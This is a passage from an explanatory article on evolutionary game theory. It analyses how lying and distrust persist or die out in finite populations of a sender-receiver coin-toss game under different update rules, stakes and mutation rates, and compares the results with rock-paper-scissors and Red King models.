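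The result does not depend on the selection strength. The population drifts outward exactly as fast as it would if players copied each other at random, so the conflict between senders and receivers moves the population around the loop but does not slow its outward drift.

This drift also gives a rough timescale, because the expected height of the hill at the population's position shrinks by the fraction 2/N² in each update step. The expected height therefore halves about every 0.35N generations, which is about 35 generations for a population of 100 and 350,000 for a population of a million.

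The same cancellation occurs under Vieira and Fontanari's rule when the stakes are equal. Their players switch only after losing a round and observing a winner, so changes are rarer. The average drift is then 1/(30N²), and the expected height takes between about 0.35N and 0.7N generations to halve. A small cycle lasts 12.6 generations, so a population of 1,000 near the centre completes dozens of cycles before its expected height halves, and a population of a million completes tens of thousands. Vieira and Fontanari describe the escape from the loops as rapid, which it is compared with exponential waiting times, but a large population can still cycle for a very long time.

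Claussen extended the result to other pairwise rules in which the switching probability depends smoothly on the payoff difference, such as the Fermi process, where the probability follows an S-shaped curve. Under these rules, the effect of selection no longer cancels in every state, but it still cancels on average. If selection moves a population with 70 percent liars and 60 percent believers outward, it moves one with 60 percent liars and 70 percent believers inward by the same amount. For the Fermi process, the average drift is again 1/(18N²).

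### Copying without mistakes

Under the rules above, players sometimes copy a strategy that is worse on average, and these mistakes might be what breaks the cycle. Galla (2010), in *Imitation, internal absorption and the reversal of local drift*, studied a rule without them, called strict imitation, in which a player switches only if the other strategy has a higher average payoff at that moment. The players who compare themselves are still chosen at random.

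If a population has as many liars as truth tellers and as many believers as disbelievers, nobody has a reason to switch, so it stays that way. A population that starts anywhere else can't reach this central state. For example, if 10 of 20 senders are liars and 11 of 20 receivers are believers, lying is slightly better than truth-telling, while receivers do equally well with either strategy. The only possible change is therefore to 11 liars and 11 believers. From there, the number of liars can rise to 12 or the number of believers can fall to 10. If believers fall to 10, senders become indifferent, but disbelief is still better for receivers, so the population next moves to 11 liars and 9 believers, missing the central state of 10 and 10.

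The other three sides of the centre work the same way. When Galla simulated populations of this size from every other starting point, all runs ended with only one strategy left in each role.

Strict imitation preserves a mix in some other games. In the hawk-dove game, two animals contest a resource, and each may fight or give way. With suitable payoffs, about half of an infinite population fights, and this mix is stable. In Galla's simulations of 100 animals, every run settled at 51 fighters. The animals compete within a single population, so each switch reduces the incentive for the next one. In matching pennies, a sender's switch changes the incentives of receivers but not those of other senders, so senders keep switching past the even mix until the receivers have responded.

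Strict imitation should still slow the loss of strategies. By the same arithmetic as before, its outward drift is weak near the centre, where players rarely have much reason to switch, and stronger further out. Mistakes in copying make the cycles end sooner, but the cycles would end without them.

### When the drift turns inward

In simulations with a selection strength of 0.3, Traulsen and colleagues found that populations of every finite size drifted outward on average under the local update, but only those below a critical size did so under the Moran process. Larger populations drifted toward the centre under the Moran process.

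In the Moran process, a player's fitness is 1 − w + wπ, where π is its average payoff. Its chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness divided by the average fitness in its role. If w is 0.1, a player who always wins has a fitness of 1 and one who always loses has 0.8, so the winner leaves 25 percent more offspring. If w is 0.01, the winner leaves only about 2 percent more.

Dividing by average fitness makes whichever role is losing adapt faster. For example, when senders win most rounds, their average fitness is high and the receivers' is low, so the division slows change among senders and speeds it up among receivers.

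Suppose most senders lie and most receivers believe them, so senders are winning. Lying spreads further among senders, which moves the population away from the centre, while disbelief spreads among receivers, which moves it toward the centre. Under the local update these movements cancel, but under the Moran process the receivers move faster, so the population moves inward overall. If most receivers disbelieve instead, the receivers are winning. Disbelief spreading among receivers now moves the population outward, truth-telling spreading among senders moves it inward, and the senders move faster. In every part of the map, the losing role's adaptation moves the population inward.

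For weak selection, Claussen found that the average drift is

1/(18N²) − w²/(450N).

As the population size N grows, the outward term shrinks as 1/N² and the inward term only as 1/N, so the inward term dominates in large populations. The two terms are equal at a critical size of N = 25/w², which is 2,500 players in each role if w is 0.1 and 250,000 if w is 0.01.

The drift reverses because the rule divides each player's payoff by the average for their role. Claussen also tested a rule that subtracts the average instead. Both roles then adapt at the same speed, so the selection terms cancel and the drift is again 1/(18N²).

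The formula for the critical size holds only if w is well below one half, assumes payoffs of 1 and −1 in both roles, and gives every possible state of the population the same weight. The last assumption is the most misleading, because a real population does not spend equal time in all states. Galla showed that the direction of the drift can depend on the population's current state. In a hawk-dove population of 100 under the local update, for example, the drift is outward when between 43 and 57 percent of the animals fight, and inward otherwise.

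The same is true of the Moran process in matching pennies. Before averaging, Claussen's expression for weak selection is 2x(1 − x)y(1 − y)/N² multiplied by 1 − Nw²m², where m is the share of rounds that senders win minus the share that receivers win. The drift is inward only if one role's lead exceeds 1/(w√N). At the critical size this threshold is 0.2, so one role must win more than 60 percent of rounds. With w at 0.1 and 10,000 players in each role, it must win more than 55 percent. When the two roles win equally often, the drift is outward whatever the population size. The critical size therefore marks a gradual change. A population somewhat above it is pulled back from wide loops but still wanders around the middle of the map, and chance can still carry it to an edge.

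### Exponentially long coexistence

In *Anomalous finite-size effects in the Battle of the Sexes*, Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey (2007) calculated that under the Moran process some strategy is certain to go extinct, but the mean time until this happens grows exponentially with N. Until then, all four strategies coexist and their shares fluctuate around one half.

The simulations used w = 0.5 and 100 players in each role, and each run started at the centre. After about 50 generations, the spread of the runs over the map had stopped changing, and after 100, fewer than one run in a thousand had lost a strategy. With pairwise comparison, the expected height of the hill in a population of this size would halve about every 35 to 70 generations.

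The runs were spread almost evenly over a wide area around the centre, with very few beyond it, because the inward pull grows with the cube of the distance from the centre. It is negligible nearby and strong further out. Making the population 16 times as large only halves the width of the fluctuations in the Battle of the Sexes, whereas it reduces them to a quarter at an ordinary stable mix, where the pull grows in proportion to the distance.

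The exponential growth depends strongly on selection. For large populations, the formula of Cremer and colleagues implies that the waiting time doubles with about every six additional players per role when w is 0.5, but only with about every 470 when w is 0.1. The Moran process therefore adds almost nothing to the waiting time of a population of a few hundred under weak selection, which agrees with Claussen's critical size of 2,500.

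The benefit also depends on players having fixed roles. Schütt and Claussen (2010), in *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, simulated rock-paper-scissors in a single population, with wins and losses of equal size. The first extinction came after an average of about 0.54N² update steps, or 540 generations for a population of 1,000, under the Moran process, the local update and the Fermi process, regardless of selection strength. Every win is another member's loss, so the population's average payoff is always zero, and dividing by the average fitness changes only the speed of the dynamics.

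The same reasoning applies when everyone in the coin-toss game alternates between sending and receiving. Each round has one winner and one loser, so if the stakes are equal, the average payoff in the population is constant. The Moran process then cannot speed up evolution in a losing role, because there is no separate group of losers. It protects lying and distrust only if senders and receivers reproduce separately.

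Schütt and Claussen also varied the penalty for losing. When the penalty was smaller than the gain from winning, the time to the first extinction grew exponentially with N under all three rules. When it was larger, extinction came sooner than in the balanced game. So even with pairwise comparison, strategies can coexist for a long time if the payoffs favor a mix, which the payoffs of the coin-toss game do not.

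### Forgetting as protection

Learners can preserve a mix without comparing themselves with an average. In the model of Nicole and colleagues, players may gradually forget past results, which makes their preferences less extreme. The model represents this by adding −λ·ln(share) to the fitness of each idea, where λ is the rate of forgetting, so rarer ideas get a larger bonus. If λ is 0.3, an idea with a share of 1 percent gets a bonus about 1.4 larger than its rival's, while the largest possible difference in average payoff is 2.

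With this bonus, the centre of the map attracts populations from everywhere else, and the simulated fixation time grew roughly exponentially with N. In one run with 500 ideas per player, the shares fluctuated around the centre for a long time before a large fluctuation eliminated an idea. Unlike mutation, forgetting cannot bring back an idea that has disappeared.

### Which populations keep all four strategies?

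Under pairwise comparison, lying and distrust in the coin-toss game cannot last much longer than a time proportional to N, whether players compare single rounds or averages. The strength of selection makes little difference. The Moran process can sustain lying and distrust for a time that grows exponentially with N, but only if roles are fixed and the population is well above the critical size. A bonus for rare strategies can also sustain them, and it does not require anyone to know the average payoff.

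Traulsen and colleagues point out that the Moran process requires perfect information about the whole population. That is a serious objection if the players are people who copy their acquaintances, for whom pairwise comparison is more plausible, but it matters less for animals that inherit their behavior. If there is room for only a certain number of butterflies, each one's success depends on how well the others do, and no butterfly has to know the average.

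Mimics and their predators could therefore keep cycling for far longer than groups of people who copy one another, at least if selection on the signal is strong enough. If a successful signal brings only 2 percent more offspring, the formula requires well over 250,000 animals on each side for cycling to persist, and predators are usually much less numerous than their prey. Claussen's calculation assumes equal numbers, so it does not show how many extra prey could make up for having fewer predators.

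## Which side wins, and why is it the one that changes more slowly?

In large populations that follow Vieira and Fontanari's rule, the players with less at stake change strategy more slowly, and they are almost always the winners once only one strategy is left in each role. If receivers have twice as much at stake as senders, they usually end up picking the wrong side of the coin every time.

### The four transition probabilities

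Each round has one winner, and a winner never copies anyone. So only the loser in the first pair drawn can switch, and the number of liars X and the number of believers Y never change in the same step. This leaves four possible changes, whose probabilities Vieira and Fontanari derive from the copying rule. Let q_s be the probability that a losing sender copies a winning sender it observes, and let q_r be the corresponding probability for receivers. Each is the role's stakes divided by the larger of the two stakes, so at least one is 1. The ratio q_r/q_s is the speed ratio γ.

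- One more liar: (N − X)·Y·X·(Y − 1)·q_s / [N²(N − 1)²]
- One fewer liar: X·(N − Y)·(N − X)·(N − Y − 1)·q_s / [N²(N − 1)²]
- One more believer: (N − Y)·(N − X)·Y·(N − X − 1)·q_r / [N²(N − 1)²]
- One fewer believer: Y·X·(N − Y)·(X − 1)·q_r / [N²(N − 1)²]

In the first line, a truth teller loses to a believer with probability (N − X)·Y/N². The second pair is a liar and a different believer, with probability X·(Y − 1)/(N − 1)². The other lines work the same way.

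In the earlier example, seven of the ten receivers disbelieve. If five of the ten senders lie and the stakes are equal, the number of liars has a 1.9 percent chance of rising at each step and a 13 percent chance of falling. The number of believers has a 5.2 percent chance of rising and the same chance of falling.

### The first role to become uniform loses

Copying mistakes depend on luck, which plays no part when everyone in the other role behaves the same way. If every sender tells the truth, every believer wins and every disbeliever loses, so a disbeliever may copy a believer, but a believer never copies a disbeliever. In the formulas, the probability that the number of believers falls by one is zero when X is zero. As long as one believer is left, belief spreads to every receiver and the receivers win.

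The other three cases are similar. If all senders lie, disbelief takes over. If all receivers believe, lying takes over, and if they all disbelieve, truth-telling takes over. The two roles can't become uniform in the same step, so one always does so first, and under this rule that role is certain to lose.

Three runs by Vieira and Fontanari, each with 1,000 players per role, show the order in which strategies died out. At γ = 0.5, the liars died out first, and then the believers won. At γ = 1, the truth tellers died out first, which let the disbelievers win. At γ = 2, the believers died out first, and the liars followed because no believers were left. Only honest senders and receivers who disbelieved them remained.

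The second stage is less certain under rules that allow mistakes even against a uniform opponent. In the local update, with payoffs of 1 and −1, a selection strength of 0.01, and only honest senders, a disbeliever who observes a believer switches with probability 0.51, and a believer who observes a disbeliever switches with probability 0.49. If 50 of 100 receivers believe when the last liar disappears, belief takes over in about 88 percent of cases. In the other 12 percent, disbelief takes over and the senders win, even though their role became uniform first.

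### Three senders and three receivers

Vieira and Fontanari's rule can change a population only if there are at least three players in each role. With two in each role, one of each type, no player ever changes type. A truth teller becomes a liar only if it loses to one believer while a liar beats another, and there is only one believer.

With three senders and three receivers, only four states have both strategies present in both roles. When a change happens, a sender switches with probability s = 1/(1 + γ) and a receiver with probability 1 − s.

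| Liars | Believers | If a sender switches | If a receiver switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No liars left: receivers win | 1 liar, 2 believers |
| 1 | 2 | 2 liars, 2 believers | No disbelievers left: senders win |
| 2 | 2 | No truth tellers left: receivers win | 2 liars, 1 believer |
| 2 | 1 | 1 liar, 1 believer | No believers left: senders win |

The four states form a ring. In each state, a switch in one role moves the population to the next state, and a switch in the other eliminates a strategy and decides the game. No other changes are possible, because a copying mistake requires at least two players of the rarer type in the other role.

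Let P be the receivers' chance of winning from a state with equal numbers of liars and believers, and Q their chance from one of the other two states. Then P = s + (1 − s)Q and Q = sP. Substituting the second equation into the first gives P = s/[1 − s(1 − s)]. Averaged over the four starting states, the receivers' chance of winning is

s(1 + s) / (2[1 − s(1 − s)]).

With equal stakes, s and the receivers' chance are both 1/2. If receivers have twice the senders' stakes, s is 1/3 and their chance falls to 2/7, or about 29 percent. If they have half the senders' stakes, their chance rises to 5/7.

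Changing slowly is an advantage here because receivers lose when they switch at the wrong moment, and a role that switches more often is more likely to switch at such a moment. The starting state also matters a good deal in such a small group. At γ = 2, receivers win with probability 3/7 when the group starts with one liar and one believer, but only 1/7 when it starts with one liar and two believers.

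### A threshold at equal stakes

For larger groups, Vieira and Fontanari estimated the fixation probabilities by running 100,000 simulations for each setting, which keeps the sampling error within about 0.3 percentage points. For 50 players per role, starting with half the senders lying and a tenth of the receivers believing, they also solved the equations for these probabilities numerically, and the results were indistinguishable from the simulations. Rounding errors make the numerical solution impractical for much larger populations.

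From an even start with equal stakes, each of the four absorbing states came up a quarter of the time. When one role had higher stakes, the two states in which the other role wins became more likely. The change around γ = 1 was gradual with 100 players per role and steeper with 200, 400 and 800. Extrapolating to ever larger populations, Vieira and Fontanari concluded that the change becomes a jump, with receivers certain to win if γ is below 1 and senders certain to win if it is above 1.

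The curves for different population sizes coincided when Vieira and Fontanari plotted them against (γ − 1)·N^0.2. If this relation holds generally, doubling the steepness of the threshold takes 32 times as many players. In a modest population, therefore, only a large difference in stakes is a good guide to who will win.

When senders win from an even start, the population ends up as liars and believers half the time and as truth tellers and disbelievers the other half, so a win for senders does not mean that lying prevails. The speed ratio determines whether receivers learn the truth, but not whether senders report it.

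### The faster role swings further

In a large population, a single switch of strategy at a bad moment rarely decides which side wins. The outcome depends on how close senders and receivers each come to losing one of their strategies as the population cycles.

If half the senders lie and a tenth of the receivers believe at the start, and γ is 2, then by the loop equation the share of believers swings between 10 and 90 percent, but the share of liars only between about 18 and 82 percent. The faster role swings further because the slower role takes a long time to change the faster one's incentives. Belief keeps falling while most senders lie, so if senders change slowly, almost all receivers have time to stop believing. Senders soon face a new majority among the receivers, so they reverse direction before going as far.

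The gap widens as the loops grow. On a loop where the share of liars falls to 1 percent, the share of believers falls to about 0.04 percent. In a population of 1,000 per role, that would leave ten liars at their low point but less than one believer at theirs. Because chance moves the population to ever wider loops, the receivers will probably lose a strategy first.

*Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species* (Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues, 2008) uses this kind of reasoning to make an estimate for rock-paper-scissors. It takes the outermost loop, which comes within one individual of an edge, and estimates how far that loop stays from the other edges. The same calculation works for the coin-toss game. On the loop where the faster role's rarer strategy falls to one player, the slower role's rarer strategy falls only to about (N/4)^(1 − 1/γ) players. The formula also covers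 faster senders if γ is the larger stakes divided by the smaller.

| Players per role | γ = 1.1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 63 | 500 |

The slower role would lose a strategy first only after a run of chance losses about as long as the number in the table. Berr and colleagues treat each further loss as having the same probability, which they set at 0.7 in one illustration. At that value, the probability of five losses in a row is 17 percent, and that of fifty in a row is about two in a hundred million. For any γ above 1, the number in the table grows without limit as N increases, which is why the slower role's victory becomes certain.

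The estimate also explains why the threshold sharpens so slowly, though it suggests a different formula. In the table, the outcome near γ = 1 depends on (γ − 1) multiplied by the logarithm of N/4, rather than by N^0.2. Simulations with 100 to 800 players can hardly distinguish the two, since N^0.2 grows by a factor of 1.5 over that range and the logarithm by a factor of 1.6. For a billion players, the threshold would be 25 times as steep as for 100 players under the power law, but only six times as steep under the logarithm. The estimate is rough, but a power law fitted to so narrow a range is weak evidence for populations of that size. Both formulas put the threshold at γ = 1 and predict a jump there as N goes to infinity.

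### When the rarer strategy is more likely to take over

In small populations, the slower role often ends up with the strategy that was rarer at the start. Vieira and Fontanari simulated 100 players per role, starting with half the senders lying and only ten receivers believing. When γ was small, the simulations almost always ended with truth tellers and believers, and rarely with liars and disbelievers, the other state in which receivers win.

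Because most receivers disbelieved, truth-telling was the better strategy for senders, and the fast-changing senders all adopted it before the receivers had changed much. The ten believers then won every round, and the other receivers copied them until no disbelievers remained. The same thing can happen with the roles exchanged. If senders change much more slowly than receivers and only a few senders lie at first, all the receivers soon become believers, and the other senders then copy the liars.

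The process works only if the faster role becomes uniform on its first swing. Otherwise, the population continues around the cycle to the opposite side, where 90 percent of receivers believe, and the original imbalance no longer matters.

The loop equation gives a rough estimate of how small γ must be for truth-telling to win early. If half the senders lie and a tenth of the receivers believe at the start, the number of liars falls to one when γ is about 1.02/ln(N/4). That is 0.32 for 100 players, 0.19 for 800 and 0.08 for a million. Truth-telling will probably take over on the first swing if γ is below this value, and the liars will probably recover if it is above.

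Vieira and Fontanari found the same slow decline in their simulations. For each population size, they searched for the values of γ at which truth tellers and believers won 60 and 80 percent of the runs. Both values shrank toward zero as N grew, and a series in 1/ln N fitted them well. The advantage of the rarer strategy therefore disappears as N goes to infinity, but so slowly that any population of realistic size would still show it if one role changed 20 times as fast as the other.

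### Do higher stakes cause defeat?

Vieira and Fontanari summarize their main result as follows: the role with the larger payoff difference is more likely to lose. This is true in their model, but payoff differences affect the transition probabilities only through q_s and q_r, the probabilities of copying a winner.

One can test this by dividing each role's payoff differences by that role's own stakes instead of by the larger of the two roles' stakes. A losing player who observes a winner in its own role then always copies it, so q_s and q_r both become 1 and the four formulas reduce to those for equal stakes. Receivers would win half the time from an even start, even if they had a hundred times as much to lose as senders.

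The reverse test leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the stakes are equal, but receivers ignore every second opportunity to copy a winner. Receivers then change half as fast, and in the three-player example their chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 5/7. Changing more slowly therefore helps a side win, and low stakes help only if they slow its change.

Whether senders' and receivers' payoffs belong on a common scale depends on what the payoffs represent. If they represent offspring, a common scale makes sense. A larger difference in survival between two kinds of prey speeds up selection among the prey, and if prey and predators had generations of equal length, their rates of change would be comparable. There is less reason to expect a common scale with people. A seller who copies a rival's sales pitch doesn't weigh the gain against what buyers stand to lose. How fast sellers and buyers change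 may depend more on how easily they can see what others in their role are doing, or on how hard it is to switch.

Vieira and Fontanari suggest that high-stakes deception can be counterproductive in the long run, and that subtle, low-risk manipulation is better for lasting influence. They give three examples from social media and politics: emotional or divisive content that algorithms spread, fictitious accounts that reduce the risk of exposure, and extreme ideas introduced in steps too small to provoke much reaction.

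The model gives little support for this advice. It sets stakes for a whole role, and individual senders can't choose a low-risk tactic over a high-risk one. Low risk also doesn't guarantee low stakes, because stakes depend on the prize for success too. A fictitious account may lower the stakes by reducing the penalty for failure. Divisive content that reaches millions may also carry little risk, but its large prize raises the stakes. Even where stakes do fall, senders benefit only if they become slower to copy each other's successes, and people who run influence campaigns seem unlikely to do that.

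The third example implies the opposite. If small steps provoke less reaction from the public, they make receivers slower, and slower receivers are more likely to win in this model. Gradual persuasion may well work, but if so, it works for reasons that the coin-toss game leaves out, such as people getting used to ideas they once rejected.

### Survival of the weakest

Rock-paper-scissors games have a similar result. *Rock-scissors-paper and the survival of the weakest* (Frean and Abraham, 2001) studied three species in a competitive loop and found that the least competitive one is the least likely to die out. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) reports that later research found the same pattern in finite well-mixed populations.

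In the model of Berr and colleagues, two individuals meet and the dominant one may convert the other to its own type. Suppose rock converts scissors at a rate of 0.2, scissors convert paper at 0.3 and paper converts rock at 0.5. Rock is the weakest species because it has the lowest conversion rate. In an infinite population, the three species cycle around a point with 30 percent rock, 50 percent scissors and 20 percent paper.

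Rock benefits from being weak because it leaves many scissors alive, and these keep down the number of paper, the only species that beats rock. Paper will therefore probably be the first to die out by chance. Only rock and scissors then remain, and rock wins, even if slowly. In simulations with 10,000 individuals, the weakest species survived almost every time unless two rates were nearly equal.

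Very small populations follow a different rule. With one individual of each species, the first conversion decides the winner. If paper converts rock, scissors face two papers and always win. Scissors therefore survive with probability 0.5, rock with 0.3 and paper with 0.2. Berr and colleagues call this the law of stay-out, because the species that takes part in the fewest conversions has the best chance. It describes populations of up to about 20, and the law of the weakest applies above about 100. The coin-toss game has no such reversal between its smallest and largest populations, since the slower role already has the advantage with three players per role.

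In both games, the first extinction determines the final winner. In rock-paper-scissors, only one strategy is slow, and it gains because its enemy dies out. In the coin-toss game, a whole role is slow, including both of its strategies. Slow receivers benefit because they still have both belief and disbelief available when the senders have only one way of reporting left, not because disbelief in particular is weak.

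Berr and colleagues relate their result to an experiment with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain produces a poison, another resists the poison but does not produce it, and the third is sensitive to it. The poison producer quickly kills the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain slowly outgrows the resistant one, which slowly outgrows the poison producer. The resistant strain had the smallest advantage over the strain it beats, and it was the only survivor when the experimenters mixed the population well. This agrees with the law of the weakest, although one experiment can hardly establish it.

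### The Red King effect

In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) showed that evolving slowly can help a species in a mutualism, a relationship from which two species both benefit. The slower species is then likely to get more than its share of the benefits. In a conflict, by contrast, biologists usually expect fast evolution to help. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place.

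In the model, each species can be generous or selfish. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, describe the interaction as a task that gives both parties a benefit of 2 if at least one is generous. The generous party bears the cost of 1, or they share it equally if both are generous. If both are selfish, neither gets anything.

| | Species 2 generous | Species 2 selfish |
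|---|---|---|
| Species 1 generous | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 |
| Species 1 selfish | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Selfish individuals do better than generous ones when more than two-thirds of the other species are generous, and worse when fewer are. An infinite population almost always moves to one of two stable outcomes, in which one species is entirely selfish and the other entirely generous. If both species evolve equally fast, half of all starting points lead to each outcome. When Gokhale and Traulsen slowed species 1 to an eighth of the speed of species 2, most starting points led to the outcome that favors species 1.

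The reason is clearest in the extreme case where species 1 hardly changes at all. Species 2 then settles on its best reply to species 1's starting mix. That reply is generosity if fewer than two-thirds of species 1 are generous. Once species 2 is generous, species 1 can slowly become selfish. If all starting mixes are equally likely, the slower species gets this favorable outcome two-thirds of the time.

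That advantage depends on the payoffs and on group size. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, point out that in this infinite-population model slowness helps only if mutual generosity pays each side more than 1, which is what a generous party gets with a selfish partner. If mutual generosity pays less than that, the threshold falls below one half and the faster species does better. When Gokhale and Traulsen let 20 individuals interact at a time, the threshold fell from two-thirds to about 6 percent, and most starting points favored the faster species.

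In both the Red King model and the coin-toss game, the faster side tends to settle first and the slower side then responds. In the Red King model, which describes a mutualism, a species can benefit from settling first if it becomes selfish, because the other species' best reply is to be generous. In the coin-toss game, the best reply always hurts the side that settled first, wherever the populations start.

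The Red King effect also does not depend on chance. It appears in infinite populations, and the outcome is stable because neither species would gain by changing. In the coin-toss game, by contrast, the slower role wins only because chance has eliminated a strategy that would still help the losers.

Frean and Abraham (2004), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, found a related effect in a two-species Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side is tempted to enjoy the other's cooperation without returning it. The fast-adapting species becomes highly cooperative, while the slow one gives little in return. They suggest this may help explain why some organisms that live inside a host seem to gain little from it.

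Both of these cases involve cooperation, but the Red Queen effect concerns conflicts, so only Vieira and Fontanari's result contradicts it. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1979 that the rabbit has an evolutionary advantage over the fox because the rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner. In the coin-toss game without mutation, the fox would win. Veller and colleagues studied a game with the same opposed interests but let mutation bring lost strategies back, and in their game the rabbit does better.

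## What if mutation keeps bringing lost strategies back?

Fixation is final only if copying is the sole source of change. But genes mutate, and people make mistakes, try new things or bring habits from elsewhere. All such changes count as mutation here.

With mutation, the coin-toss game has no absorbing states, so neither role wins for good. The share of the time each role wins in the long run depends on how often mutants appear, and it is easiest to calculate when they are rare.

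### The rare-mutation method

If mutations are rare enough, each mutant's strategy either dies out or takes over before the next mutant appears. The population then spends almost all its time in states where everyone in the same role uses the same strategy, and it moves between these states by changing one role's strategy at a time. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (Veller and Hayward, 2018) turns this idea into a method for games with several roles, building on a 2006 theorem by Drew Fudenberg and Lorens Imhof for a single population.

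A modeler can ignore the mixed populations and calculate only how often the population moves from one uniform state to another. With 100 senders and 100 receivers, this reduces the coin-toss game from 10,201 combinations of liars and believers to four. The rate of each move is the number of mutants per generation multiplied by the fixation probability, the chance that one mutant's strategy takes over its role. These rates determine the share of time the population spends in each state.

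Having two roles makes the fixation probabilities easy to find. While a mutant sender's strategy spreads, all receivers still behave alike, so the mutant's payoff advantage stays constant. In the Moran process, the fixation probability is then

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N),

where r is the mutant's fitness divided by that of the other players in its role. In a population of 100, a mutant with 10 percent higher fitness takes over 9 percent of the time. It usually dies out early on, while it has few copies. A mutant without any advantage takes over 1 percent of the time, and if the other players are 10 percent fitter than the mutant, its chance is about 7 in a million.

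Veller and Hayward's proof assumes that any strategy in use has some chance of spreading, however badly it does. Vieira and Fontanari's rule breaks this assumption because a winner never copies a loser. The method still works for this rule if each role has at least three players, because copying eventually makes every mixed population uniform and mutation can lead from any uniform state to any other.

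### Time shares in the coin-toss game

In each uniform state, only a mutant in the losing role does better than the players around it, and if its strategy takes over, that role starts winning. Rare mutations therefore move the population through the four uniform states in a cycle, in the same order as in an infinite population, but the population stays in each state for a long time.

How long a role keeps winning depends on how quickly the losing role finds its way out. Let μ_s be the probability that a sender mutates to the other strategy in one generation, and ρ_s the fixation probability of a sender mutant that does better than the rest. For receivers, the corresponding quantities are μ_r and ρ_r. With N players in each role, a receiver-winning state lasts 1/(Nμ_sρ_s) generations on average, and a sender-winning state lasts 1/(Nμ_rρ_r). The population alternates between the two kinds of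 state, so receivers win a share

μ_rρ_r / (μ_rρ_r + μ_sρ_s)

of the time. This leaves out the rare cases in which a harmful mutant takes over.

The stakes affect how often each side wins by changing the fixation probabilities. Suppose players reproduce according to the Moran process, with a fitness of e^(wπ), where w is the selection strength and π the average payoff. Let w be 1, the senders' stakes 1 and the receivers' stakes 2, with equal mutation rates. A mutant sender that wins every round then has e times the fitness of the losing senders, and in a large population it takes over with probability 1 − e^(−1), or 0.632. For a mutant receiver, the probability is 1 − e^(−2), or 0.865. Receivers therefore win 0.865/(0.865 + 0.632), or about 58 percent, of the time.

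With 1,000 players per role and a mutation rate of one in 100 million, each receiver-winning state would last about 158,000 generations and each sender-winning state about 116,000. Receivers do better because they escape losing states sooner than senders do.

The size of this advantage depends on the selection strength. The next table keeps the stakes at 1 and 2, with 1,000 players per role, and includes the cases where a harmful mutant takes over.

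| Selection strength (w) | Share of time receivers win |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 51% |
| 0.001 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 66% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 3 | 51% |

At the top of the table, selection is so weak that mutants take over largely by chance. In the middle, the fixation probability is nearly proportional to the stakes, so receivers win about two-thirds of the time. Under very strong selection, almost every favored mutant takes over, so higher stakes can hardly raise the fixation probability.

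### Mutation removes the slower role's advantage

Under Vieira and Fontanari's rule, individuals never copy others with lower payoffs, so a favored mutant in an otherwise uniform population always takes over (both fixation probabilities are 1). If the mutation rates are equal, each role wins half the time, even if one has a hundred times as much at stake as the other. Even very rare mutation therefore removes the slower role's near-certain victory in large populations in the long run. Under the Moran process, the role with higher stakes does better.

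The two results describe different stages in the history of the same population. *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games* (2024) separates these stages for a single population with two strategies. On the timescale set by rare mutation, a mixed population becomes uniform almost at once, and each strategy's chance of taking over depends on the starting mix. The population then switches between uniform states at rates that depend on the fixation probabilities of single mutants.

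In the coin-toss game, Vieira and Fontanari's result applies to the initial fixation, and the time shares apply to everything after it. With 1,000 players per role, the initial fixation takes on the order of a thousand generations. At a mutation rate of one in 100 million, the slower role's victory then lasts 100,000 generations on average. Someone watching only the first 20,000 generations would probably conclude that the slower role had won permanently.

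The speed of copying affects how long a takeover lasts, but when mutations are rare, takeovers are short compared with the waits between them. Copying slowly helps a role only while both roles are mixed, because the slower role is then less likely to lose a strategy first. If a second mutant appears in the other role before the first finishes spreading, both roles are mixed again, and the slower role may regain some of its advantage.

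### Other ways to evolve faster

Veller and colleagues studied the same conflict with payoffs of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. They started with 50 players per role, a selection strength of 0.05 and a mutation rate of 0.001. To make one role evolve more slowly, they gave it a generation time ten times as long, a tenth of the mutation rate or a tenth of the selection strength. In a fourth comparison, they varied the speed of evolution by giving one role 25 players and the other 250. After 50,000 generations, the slower role was at a strong disadvantage in all four cases.

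For rare mutations, they also derived exact time shares, which include harmful mutants that take over by chance. Only one role changes at a time, so every takeover reverses which role is winning. Let m be the first role's mutation rate divided by the second's, and let β be the number of times likelier a favored mutant is to take over than a harmful one. If the roles are otherwise equal, the time the first role spends winning, divided by the time it spends losing, is

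(1 + βm) / (m + β).

With 50 players and a selection strength of 0.05, β is about 11, and a role that mutates at a tenth of the other's rate wins about 16 percent of the time. In a much larger population, where harmful mutants almost never take over, it would win only 9 percent of the time.

A shorter generation time or a larger population has the same effect as a higher mutation rate, because each produces more mutants per year. If there were a hundred butterflies for every jay, with equal mutation rates and fixation probabilities, the butterflies would produce a hundred times as many mutants and the jays would win only about 1 percent of the time.

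A role's mutations help it mainly while it is losing, because mutants in a winning role do worse than the players around them and soon disappear. Receivers who experiment only after being misled would therefore escape from bad states as quickly as receivers who experiment constantly, without losing payoff by abandoning a strategy that works. If people search harder for alternatives when they have more to lose, higher stakes would help the losing side even under Vieira and Fontanari's rule.

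How soon the long-run shares apply depends on the conflict and the mutation rate. In Veller and colleagues' examples with 50 players per role, the starting state stopped mattering after 100 to 1,000 generations. When selection is strong, this happens sooner in larger populations, because they produce more mutants and selection favors every step of the circuit. In a mutualism, a population can leave a stable outcome only by evolving against selection, and the time this takes grows exponentially with population size.

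### Frequent mutation stabilizes the centre

When mutants appear often, the population no longer has time to become uniform between them. For an infinite population, one can add mutation directly to the replicator equations. Suppose every player switches to the other strategy in its role at rate μ. A share 1 − x of the senders are truth tellers, who become liars at this rate, while the share x of liars become truth tellers. The net effect on x is μ(1 − x) − μx, or μ(1 − 2x). The equations become

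dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1) + μ(1 − 2x)

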